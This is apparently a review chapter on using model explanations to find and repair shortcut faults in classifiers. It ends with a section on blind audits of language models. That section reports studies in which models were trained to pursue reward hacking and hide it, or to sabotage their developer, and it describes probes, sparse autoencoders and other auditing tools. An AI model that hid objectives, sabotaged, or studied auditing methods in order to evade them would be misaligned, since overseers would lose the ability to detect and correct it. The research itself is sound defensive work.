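Models can have faults other than shortcuts. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, the model's weights, and the images the model received after training. They checked whether saliency maps changed enough to reveal each fault.

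In one experiment, researchers planted a shortcut by pasting every bird in a set of photographs onto a sky background and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When a network trained on these pictures was shown the backgrounds alone, it gave 97% of them the label of the matching animal. The researchers then compared maps from 15 feature attribution methods with a reference mask of the background. The similarity ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means that two images are identical, and they concluded that the maps identify the shortcut.

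These scores probably make the maps look better than they are. The researchers built the reference mask from a map of the background without an animal, so a method could score well just because its map changed little when an animal was added. They also used a simpler mask, with all the weight on the background and none on the animal. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the simpler mask, but two scored below 0.08. One of these was VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of an image. It had the highest score (0.98) on the other mask. Nearly blank maps could produce this pattern, because they would resemble each other but not the simpler mask. Still, most of the methods put a lot of weight on the background.

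The maps were much less useful for other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the map for a mislabelled image looked almost the same as the map from a model trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). They also randomised the weights of a trained network one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Guided backpropagation, which changes how gradients pass back through the network, and several related methods still produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers had been randomised.

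Finally, the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. Its gradient maps looked fairly similar to those from a network trained on clothing (a similarity score of 0.70), but the two networks' rankings of the pixels by importance had almost no correlation (0.001). A person judging the maps by eye could easily miss that the network was receiving the wrong kind of image.

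### What people did with the maps

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They recruited the participants through a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's answers and saliency maps. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason for each rating.

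People rejected models with most kinds of fault, but usually because their answers were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on a model's predictions and fail to identify defective models from the maps. This was almost inevitable for some of the faults. In the version with bad labels, for example, the researchers had randomised all the training labels, so most of the model's answers would have been wrong and people could see that without a map.

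The model with a shortcut was a better test of the maps, because its predictions gave participants no reason to reject it. The researchers had given each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. Participants saw pictures with the same pairings, so the model's answers would nearly all have been right.

| Maps | Average rating of the sound model | Average rating of the shortcut model | Difference |
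|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 3.88 | 2.35 | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 | −0.2 |

Adebayo and colleagues describe people as uncertain about the shortcut model, because the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended it. But people who saw gradients or SmoothGrad rated it at least 1.5 points below the sound model, which looks more like success than failure. Most participants also said the shortcut model's maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. With integrated gradients, people gave both models middling ratings.

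Every group saw maps, so we can't be sure that the maps caused the difference. The pictures were strange, and someone who noticed that every chihuahua was in front of a blue sky might have become suspicious without a map. But the people who saw integrated gradients looked at equally strange pictures and did not mark the shortcut model down, so the other two kinds of map probably did help.

### Measuring known faults, unknown faults and false alarms

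Adebayo and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate the stage of bone development), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the images of one class.

They needed to be sure that the model really relied on the signal, so they defined a spurious score. If s is the signal, j is the class it goes with, and f(x) is the model's answer for image x, then

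spurious score = P( f(x with s added) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

For example, if a model assigns 200 untagged X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty", but assigns 180 of them to "pre-puberty" once they have a tag, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

They then used the similarity between saliency maps to measure three things.

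- **Known fault:** how closely the faulty model's maps, for images with the signal, match a mask that marks only the signal. A high value is good.
- **Unknown fault:** how similar the faulty and sound models' maps are for images without the signal. A high value is bad, because the user would see nothing unusual.
- **False alarm:** how similar the two models' maps are for images with the signal. A high value is bad, because a sound model would look faulty.

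In their results for the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues treat a similarity of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Signal and method | Known fault | Unknown fault | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradients | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradients | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

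The maps marked the tag fairly well when it was in the image, but they barely marked the blur.

The figures for unknown faults are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. But a similarity of 0.37 means the two models' maps were quite different, which by this measure should count as a sign of the fault. The difference may be useless in practice, since a person with only one model has no map from a sound model for comparison. Two sound models might also produce maps that differ this much.

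The clearest evidence about false alarms comes from comparing the sound model's maps with the mask that marks only the tag. For the hand X-rays, the similarity between the gradient maps and this mask was 0.65 for the faulty model and 0.56 for the sound one; for the dog photographs, the figures were 0.71 and 0.76. So a map may highlight a tag about as strongly when the model ignores the tag as when the model relies on it.

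*Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarked images, argues that explanations depend on how much a feature stands out rather than on how informative it is for the task. The same problem may arise with sound. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech, and the explanations located the coughs well (an AUC of 0.92). But in the paper's example recording, a model trained without planted coughs also gave some weight to the cough. The researchers think the cough slightly affected this model because coughs were rare in its training data. A listener would therefore have to decide how much weight on the cough indicates a fault.

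Some explanation methods follow a model's behaviour more closely than others. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gradually trained a model to respond to a planted trigger, and checked whether the explanations covered more of the trigger as the model's response grew. In one example, the correlation between coverage and response was 0.98 for gradient maps and 0.61 for LIME. The paper reports that methods chosen with such tests were better at detecting shortcuts.

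Adebayo and colleagues also tested a concept-scoring method called TCAV. To test for a hospital tag, a user collects images with and without tags and trains a simple classifier to separate them by the network's internal activity. The classifier gives a direction in that activity that corresponds to "more tag", and the score measures how much the model's output for a class changes along that direction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it raised no false alarm for the sound model. But when the researchers compared scores only for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would check, they could not tell the faulty model from the sound one.

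### Telling people what to look for

The 2022 study also had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study, but one group saw only the models' predictions. The researchers told half the participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Shortcut model, not told | Sound model, told | Shortcut model, told |
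|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about shortcuts, and that only TCAV worked for those who had. They count a method as effective if people clearly reject the faulty model, so a median of 3, which is neutral, does not qualify.

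But a drop from 4 to 3 could still be a partial success if the sound model's rating did not also fall. Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations still gave the sound model 4, so the explanations seem to have made them doubt only the faulty model. Those who saw influential training examples gave both models 3, so they were more doubtful in general and no better at telling the models apart.

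Whether a one-point difference is enough also depends on the decision. If a company deploys only models rated 4 or higher, people with SmoothGrad or TCAV would have approved only the sound model. If it deploys every model rated above 2, they would have approved both. To choose between the two models, people only need to rate the sound one higher, which those with SmoothGrad or TCAV did.

With TCAV, people who had been warned about shortcuts rated the faulty model 2 and the sound model 3. People who had not been warned rated them 3 and 4, so the gap was one point in both groups. The warning may have made people harsher without making them better at finding the fault, which makes TCAV's success in the warned group less impressive.

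These findings rest on small differences between medians, which are a crude summary of ratings on a five-point scale. People who were told about shortcuts but saw no explanation rated the faulty model one point higher than the sound one, which suggests that a one-point difference can arise by chance. Among people who had not been told about shortcuts, the drop in the faulty model's rating was statistically significant for all three methods. But Adebayo and colleagues analysed each model's ratings separately, so they did not test whether explanations lowered the faulty model's rating by more than the sound model's. That comparison would settle whether the one-point drop was a partial success.

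### Transparent models

If a model is simple enough to read, its faults should in principle be easier to see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula's weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features or eight, but both versions gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments.

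The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whether or not the number of bathrooms made sense. The researchers therefore made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula predicted far too high a price. In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who saw the formula's weights corrected this price less than people who did not (p = 0.003), even though the weight for bathrooms gave them the information they needed to spot the problem. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, had the same result.

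People who saw the weights of the two-feature formula predicted its output better than the other groups did, but this better understanding didn't help them notice when it was wrong.

The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment. In the third, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected the mistakes better than before. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

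These experiments measured whether people corrected a particular prediction, not whether they would have rejected the model. The effect was less consistent for the other unusual apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights made worse estimates of its price, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. Still, these experiments are good evidence that showing people how a model works does not by itself help them find its mistakes. They are far larger than the others in this section, and the researchers predicted the result of the second one in advance.

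### Confirming a suspicion and discovering a fault

Confirming a suspected fault is a different task from discovering one that nobody suspects. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that users can confirm a model's reliance on a visible shortcut with explanations if they already know what to look for. Their computational results support this for TCAV, but less strongly for saliency maps, because these can highlight a tag that the model ignores.

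But a person who suspects a shortcut can often test for it more simply, by adding the suspected feature to some images and seeing whether the model's answers change. The spurious score measures this without using explanations. The test also works for the blur, which neither the maps nor TCAV could reliably detect. Explanations are more useful for confirming a suspicion when the feature is hard to add or remove, such as a patient's age in an X-ray. Otherwise, their main advantage would be in finding faults that nobody has thought to test for, and the evidence that they can do this is weaker.

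People sometimes discover such faults without being told about them. Nobody told the graduate students about the snow, or told the crowd workers in the newsgroup experiment that "Posting" was a shortcut. In both cases the shortcut was easy to see and clearly irrelevant to the task.

The shortcut also appeared in many of the examples. A rarer shortcut would be much harder to find, however good the explanations were. If a hospital tag appears on 2% of X-rays, a person who looks at ten random X-rays has an 18% chance of seeing at least one tag, and would need to look at about 114 to have a 90% chance.

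Even when an explanation shows the shortcut, people may not treat it as a problem. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), participants saw concept-based explanations of how an AI system had classified a scene. They did not seem to care whether the explanation suggested the system had used the background. The researchers think such explanations may not let people draw valid conclusions about what a system has learned.

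Some recent methods try to make faults easier to find by listing possible ones. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the parts of many recordings that most influenced a classifier, and use audio-language models to describe each part. They then use a language model to find concepts that recur in the descriptions. In one test, the method showed that a classifier was using laughter to detect applause. A person can read a short list of concepts much faster than listen to hundreds of clips, and doesn't have to guess in advance which concepts the classifier might be using.

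*UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic way to check suspected faults in text classifiers. For example, if a director's name appears mostly in positive film reviews, the method compares how often the model labels negative reviews as positive when they mention the name and when they don't. If the rate is significantly higher for reviews that mention the name, the method tests the name further.

A person still has to decide which items on such a list are faults. For example, laughter and applause often occur together in real recordings, so a classifier that uses laughter to detect applause may do well on some recordings and badly on others.

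## Experiments in which people repair a model

A person who finds a shortcut in a model can keep the model and correct it. They can then retrain it, look at the new explanations, and repeat the process until the model's reasons look right.

People can correct a model in several ways. Suppose a classifier relies on the word "Posting", as the one in the newsgroup experiment did. A user could delete the word from all the training posts or give it less weight. They could also add training posts that contain "Posting" but are about Christianity, so that the word no longer predicts the class. Or a developer could change the training objective, the quantity that training minimises, so that relying on "Posting" counts as an error. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes systems that accept corrections to labels and feature weights, and one in which users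 correct a written explanation by adding constraints.

Recruited users made the corrections in only some of the experiments below. In the others, a program or the researchers made them. Those experiments can show how much a good correction helps, but not whether users would make one.

### Editing the weight of each word

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, compared editing a model with giving it more labels. Their program, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into hockey and baseball folders. It shows the words behind each decision and a chart of every word the classifier uses, with a bar for each topic. People can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down. They can also label messages by saying which folder they belong in.

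The classifier is a naive Bayes model, which is simple enough for an edit to take effect at once. It gives each topic c a score

score(c) = Pr(c) · Π Pr(w | c)

and picks the topic with the higher score. Here Pr(c) is the share of training messages that are about c, and the product runs over the words in the message. The model estimates the probability of word w in messages about c as

Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (the sum of p + F over all the words)

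where F is the number of times the word appears in the training messages about c. The number p is normally 1, and it stops an unseen word from getting a probability of zero. Dragging a bar changes p, which has the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of the word.

Suppose "goalie" appears once in the hockey messages and never in the baseball messages, and the sum in the formula is 100 for both topics. The word's probability is then 2% for hockey and 1% for baseball, so it favours hockey by two to one. If a user raises p for hockey from 1 to 7, the probability becomes 8/106, and the word favours hockey by about 7.5 to one. The program rescales p as more labels come in, so that the labels don't outweigh the user's edits.

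The 77 participants had little or no programming experience, and had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible. It started with ten labelled messages, and participants could label up to 1,185 more. Forty people used the full program. The other 37 used a version without explanations or word editing, so they could only label messages. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, where 1 is perfect.

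| | Could edit words | Could only label |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 61 | – |
| F1 gain per action | 0.0034 | 0.0016 |
| Final F1, short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |

People who could edit words did better with the classifiers they worked on than people who only labelled, and each of their actions helped about twice as much. The gain per action slightly overstates their advantage, because both groups had half an hour and the people who only labelled took many more actions in that time.

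However, these classifiers used very few words. EluciDebug started with the ten most informative words, and people who could only label messages could not add more. When Kulesza and colleagues rebuilt everyone's classifier with every word in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled scored higher instead, 0.94 to 0.87.

The 0.87 came from rebuilt classifiers that used people's labels but ignored their edits. An ordinary classifier with 47 labels therefore did about as well as a classifier with a short list of words, the same labels and 61 edits. The edits seem mostly to have made up for the program's limit on the number of words.

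The explanations may still have helped people decide which messages to label. The people who could only label were never ahead of the others after the same number of actions, even when the classifiers used every word. But this group lacked both the explanations and the editing tools, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the reasons from the effect of being able to change them.

Afterwards, everyone took a test of how the classifier works. People who had used the full program scored 15.8 out of 24, compared with 10.4 for the others. Most of the difference came from questions about words that happened to appear in a topic's training messages but had no obvious link to the topic (6.8 against 2.8 out of 8). Both groups did well on obvious words (7.3 and 6.7) and badly on the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6). However, the people who had used the full program had a chart of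 important words in front of them during the test, so they may have read some of the answers from it instead of remembering how the classifier worked.

People who scored higher on the test also tended to have better classifiers (a correlation of 0.28), but this correlation pools the two groups, so it may only reflect that one group did better on both measures. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) found a similar link among 62 people who customised a music recommender over five days. Half received an extra 15 minutes of teaching about how the recommender worked, and they understood it better than the other half did, both that day and five days later. The people whose understanding improved most were more likely to get the recommender working to their satisfaction. However, satisfaction is a weaker test than accuracy, and people may also learn more about a program when it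 is working well.

### Deleting words

Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the faulty newsgroup classifier by deleting words. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with up to ten words highlighted in each post, and marked the words the classifier should not use. For each worker, the researchers removed the marked words from the training data and trained a new classifier. Five more workers then cleaned each of these ten classifiers, which produced 50, and a third round produced 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each final classifier was the result of just under 11 minutes of work.

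The classifier's accuracy on the web pages about religion was 57.3% before the workers deleted any words. Their deletions improved it, and helped more when submodular pick chose the posts than when the posts were random. Workers removed about 200 words over the three rounds with submodular pick and 157 with random posts. They largely agreed about what to remove. At least half of the workers chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

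This is some of the best evidence that ordinary people can repair a model. The workers had no training in machine learning and didn't know about the web pages, so they couldn't have tailored their deletions to those pages. But no group deleted words without seeing explanations. Many of the shortcuts were names and pieces of message headers, which someone might easily have crossed off a plain list of the most common words.

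The workers also repaired only a classifier known to be faulty, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have damaged a sound one.

### Switching off hidden features

A neural network combines words into hidden features, so deleting a word may not remove what the network has learned from it. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) let people switch off these features instead. For each of a network's 30 features, ten crowd workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, such as "love love" and "loves his", and said which class the cloud suggested. If the majority didn't choose the class that the feature supported, *FIND* switched the feature off.

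The last step of such a network turns the features into probabilities. With FIND it becomes

probabilities = softmax((W ⊙ Q) f + b)

where f lists the values of the 30 features, W holds their weights for each class, and b is a constant for each class. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to one. Q is a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights cell by cell (⊙), and filling a feature's column with zeros switches the feature off. FIND then retrains the remaining weights on the original training data.

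The researchers first checked whether people could judge features from word clouds. They sorted each network's features into three groups of ten by the workers' ratings and switched off one group at a time. Performance fell most without the ten highest-rated features. Switching off the ten lowest-rated features slightly improved a classifier of restaurant reviews. It made a classifier of product reviews slightly worse, so even features that looked useless to people contained some useful information.

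The next experiments used networks with more serious problems. For the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, workers voted to switch off about 14 of the 30 features. The average F1 score rose by 6.8 points on the web pages, which were new data, from 0.731 to 0.799. It fell by 2.5 points on newsgroup posts like those in the training set, from 0.853 to 0.828. The repair is therefore worth making if more than about 27% of the cases the model will handle resemble the new data.

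Networks trained on clothing reviews had no obvious shortcut, so they give some idea of what people do to a reasonably sound model. The workers' votes switched off only six features, one of which responded to phrases such as "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews but have little to do with quality. Performance on reviews of music, restaurants and mixed products improved, though less than in the religion task, so in this case people didn't damage the model by being too suspicious.

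People did less well with gender bias. One set of networks classified short biographies as those of surgeons or nurses, and made more mistakes about female surgeons and male nurses. The workers' choices reduced this bias. A measure of how much the rate of missed cases differed between men and women fell from 0.338 to 0.149. But in networks that detected abusive language, the workers' choices made gender bias worse, even though their instructions told them not to treat gendered words as evidence.

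Many features in those networks responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and the workers left them on because they indicated abuse. With 12 other features gone, the retrained networks may have relied on these even more. One annotator then switched off every feature that involved gendered words, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced most measures of bias, but the F1 score fell by 4% on the original dataset and 1% on another. When a feature mixes a shortcut with useful information, the user can't remove the shortcut without losing the information too.

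### Adding counterexamples

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) turn a correction into new training data. They call the general approach explanatory interactive learning. Their method, CAIPI, repeats four steps.

1. The program picks an example, usually one about which the model is unsure, and shows the user the model's answer and a LIME explanation.
2. If the answer is wrong, the user gives the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks the irrelevant parts.
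3. For each marked part, the program makes one or more copies of the example in which that part has a different value, often a random one, but the label stays the same.
4. The program adds the copies to the training data and retrains the model.

In the copies, the marked part no longer goes with the label, so relying on it stops helping the model predict the label. Unlike a special training formula, this method works with almost any model.

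To test the method, Teso and Kersting added a small patch to a corner of every picture in a set of clothing photographs. The patch's shade depended on the type of clothing in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained on these pictures classified 48% of the test pictures correctly. Adding one counterexample for each training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%.

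In this test, a program made the corrections instead of a user. It used the known location of the patch to correct every training picture, which a person would be unlikely to do by hand for a large dataset. Corrections made by people would also contain mistakes and omissions.

The corrections worked better with some models than with others. In another simulation, two rules both gave the right answer for every training image, and the corrections favoured one of them. They had little effect on a model that tends to spread its weight over many features, but they clearly moved a similar model that tends to use few features towards the favoured rule. A correction can rule out some of the ways to fit the data, but the training method still determines which of the remaining ones the model learns.

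Teso and Kersting recruited 17 students to watch a model learn, but did not ask them to correct it. The students saw the same images and the same answers three times. Without explanations, 35% thought that the model had learned the right rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to highlight the right pixels, and fell to 12% when they did not. The explanations strongly affected the students' trust, but this isn't evidence that the students could have repaired the model.

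People may also correct the explanation rather than the model. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) reports the concern that methods like CAIPI depend on explanations that can be unfaithful. Users can't mark a shortcut that LIME misses, and they waste time on a nonexistent fault if LIME highlights a feature the model doesn't use.

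### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build the correction into the training objective. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Their loss has three terms:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalizes wrong answers, so it is small when the model gives high probabilities to the right classes. The label yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives to that class.

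The middle term penalizes the model for wrong reasons, meaning reliance on parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant. A_nd is 1 if part d of example n, such as a pixel, is marked, and 0 otherwise, so unmarked pixels add nothing. The derivative is the slope of the model's log probabilities, summed over the classes, as that part x_nd changes. A steep slope at a marked pixel means a small change to the pixel would have a large effect on the output. The term squares each marked pixel's slope and multiplies it by λ₁, which sets the size of the penalty. With λ₁ = 1000, which the researchers used in most experiments, a marked pixel with a slope of 0.1 adds 10 to the loss, and one with a slope of 0.05 adds 2.5.

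The last term is a common penalty on large weights, θᵢ, which discourages needlessly complicated models.

Checking accuracy on held-back data, the usual way to set a number like λ₁, is misleading here because that data contains the same shortcut and would favour a small penalty. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. They found that a value ten times too high or too low made little difference, but a much higher one left the model guessing at random.

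The researchers tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal digits. They made all the marks themselves, so this shows that the penalty works when someone knows exactly where the shortcut is.

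Marking can take less work than this suggests. In an artificial task with small coloured images, the network switched to a different rule when about 5% of the training images had marks. Fifty marked images were enough if some of them appeared in every batch of training data.

More fundamentally, a model can avoid the penalty and still use the shortcut. The derivative measures the effect of a slight change in a pixel, but a shortcut may depend on large changes. Suppose every patch in the training data is either dark or light. A network's output could stay flat around each of those shades and jump between them. Its slope would be zero at every training example, so the penalty would be zero, but changing a patch from dark to light would still change the network's answer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the slope can be zero for inputs far from the point where the answer changes.

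This can't have happened much with the digits, because the random patches in the test would have exposed it. But the paper reports something similar in a variant that needs no human marks. This variant trains networks in rounds. After each round, it marks the pixels with the steepest slopes as irrelevant, and the next network is penalized for relying on them. On the digits, the second network avoided the patches and did about as well as one trained on normal digits. By the last round, though, some networks had started to use the patches again. The automatic marks covered only the steepest slopes, so parts of the patches may have escaped the penalty.

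A clean explanation after the repair is therefore weak evidence that the shortcut is gone, especially when training directly rewarded clean explanations. A better check is to change the suspected feature and see whether the answers change. The variant could also help people choose a model, since it produces several networks with different reasons for their answers, and an expert could pick the most sensible one. Ross and colleagues propose this but didn't test it with experts.

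### Removing features inside a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply much the same idea as FIND to a small language model, Pythia-70M. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that rewrites each list x as a sum of features:

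x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a pattern of activity that ideally corresponds to one concept, and fᵢ measures how active that pattern is. Only a few features are active at a time. The constant b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the sum does not capture, which accounted for 1% to 15% of the variation.

Their repair method, SHIFT, starts by finding the features that matter for a classifier's accuracy. A feature's effect is the change in the classifier's performance when the feature's activity is set to zero. There are too many features to test one by one, so the researchers estimate these effects from gradients. A person then looks at the texts that most activate each important feature and removes the feature if they judge it irrelevant to the task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the example of features that detect feminine pronouns.

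The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Of the 67 features that mattered to the classifier, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant. They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The table also shows how often each classifier's answers matched the person's gender, which would be 50% if gender played no part, and its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

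| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Most of the improvement came from removing features. Retraining used the same misleading biographies, so the classifier could have started using gender again through other features, but its predictions still matched gender close to 50% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the classifier stopped relying on gender than a new set of explanations would be.

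The researchers also removed the 55 features that contributed most to guessing gender on the balanced data, instead of choosing features by their own judgement. That classifier got the same 88.5% of professions right but did worse on the worst group (62.9%). So their judgement was about as good as a selection that used labels they would not normally have. They could not choose individual neurons by judgement, because they found almost none of them interpretable.

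But the people who judged the features had set up the experiment and knew that gender was the shortcut. Workers who didn't know this might have missed some features or disagreed about which were relevant. The crowd workers in the FIND experiments kept features that mixed gender with occupation, even after a warning about gender. Sparse autoencoders may reduce that problem by separating concepts better. However, this experiment doesn't test whether ordinary users would benefit.

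### More labels or balanced data instead

In the EluciDebug experiment, labelling more messages worked better than editing words once the classifier could use every word. But that classifier's problem was too little data, not misleading data. If a model relies on a shortcut, more labelled examples from the same source will usually contain the same misleading pattern.

Ross and colleagues describe a model that predicted whether pneumonia patients would return to hospital. It learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had done better because they had received better care. Many more records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, but a doctor could have seen the problem at once in an explanation. Deleting asthma from the data would only partly repair the model, because it would then ignore something that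 raises the risk.

A correction can also reduce the number of labelled examples a model needs, if it contains enough information. In the task with coloured images, a network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy without marks. It needed fewer than 100 when the researchers marked every pixel except the four corners, which were enough to give the right answer. Marking those pixels came close to giving the network the rule. When the researchers marked only the corners and left the network to find the other rule, its accuracy with small amounts of training data was lower than without marks.

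Using labels from a different source is a stronger alternative to removing features. In the experiment with professors and nurses, a classifier trained on balanced data was as accurate overall as the repaired one and slightly more accurate for the worst-performing group, and nobody had to interpret any features. The case for removing features therefore depends on balanced labels being hard to get. The original training data had no male nurses or female professors, so methods like Kumar's, which give more weight to such exceptions, would have had none to use.

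That is an extreme case. A developer who suspects that gender is the problem could look for biographies of male nurses elsewhere, but the comparison doesn't show how many they would need. If a few dozen were enough, collecting them could easily be quicker than interpreting 67 features.

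## Blind audits of language models

Investigators in a blind audit don't know what they are looking for, unlike the researchers who removed gender from the biography classifier. One team trains a hidden aim or habit into a language model, and other people, or automated auditors, try to find it with different tools. The organisers know the right answer, so they can count how often auditors find it with and without a particular tool.

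A blind audit is a better test of debugging than a demonstration on a known fault, because someone who knows the fault can pick the explanations that show it and ignore the rest. A blind investigator sees the same clues mixed with many irrelevant ones, and has to think of the right fault before confirming it. The experiments with planted faults in image classifiers suggested that thinking of the fault is harder than confirming it.

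### Audits by human teams

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran a blind audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores from the training process instead of doing what the scores were meant to encourage (reward hacking), then trained it to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim.

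Three of the four teams found the hidden aim, which shows that blind investigators can do it but not how often they would. The result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. Four teams are also too few to compare tools. If a team with more access succeeds where another fails, its members may have been more skilful or luckier.

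Unlike a human team that has learned the answer, an automated auditor can start afresh and audit the same model blind repeatedly. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an automated auditor that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. The auditor found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

In most of these exercises every model has something wrong with it, so they don't measure how often auditors wrongly flag a sound model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two sound models alongside three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither sound model. That is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all sound models would still have a one in four chance of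 clearing both. The researchers also hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

### The tools

Several auditing tools are designed to interpret a language model's internal activity, the lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text.

A probe is the simplest, and works like the classifier inside TCAV. A researcher collects texts with and without some property, such as harmful requests, and fits a formula that separates them by the model's activity, usually

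score = w · x + b

where x is the list of numbers, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. A high score on a new text suggests that the model's activity reflects the property. The researcher has to choose the property in advance, and as *LatentQA* points out, a probe's output is only a number or a single word.

A sparse autoencoder, which splits activity into features as in the repair of the biography classifier, doesn't require the auditor to choose a property. The auditor runs the model on some prompts and reads short descriptions of the active features, which another language model has usually written. There may be hundreds of descriptions, so the auditor needs a way to pick the informative ones. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, rank each feature f by

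score(f) = (average activity of f on the prompt) · log(1/d)

where d is how often the feature is active in a large collection of text. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activity of 2 that is active 10% of the time scores 4.6. A feature with an average activity of only 1 that is active 0.1% of the time scores 6.9, so the rarer feature ranks higher.

The logit lens takes the model's last step, which turns activity into a prediction of the next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. The result is a list of words that the activity at that layer favours.

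Other methods produce sentences. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. *LatentQA* trains such a model on examples of activity paired with questions and answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a method that learns without correct answers.

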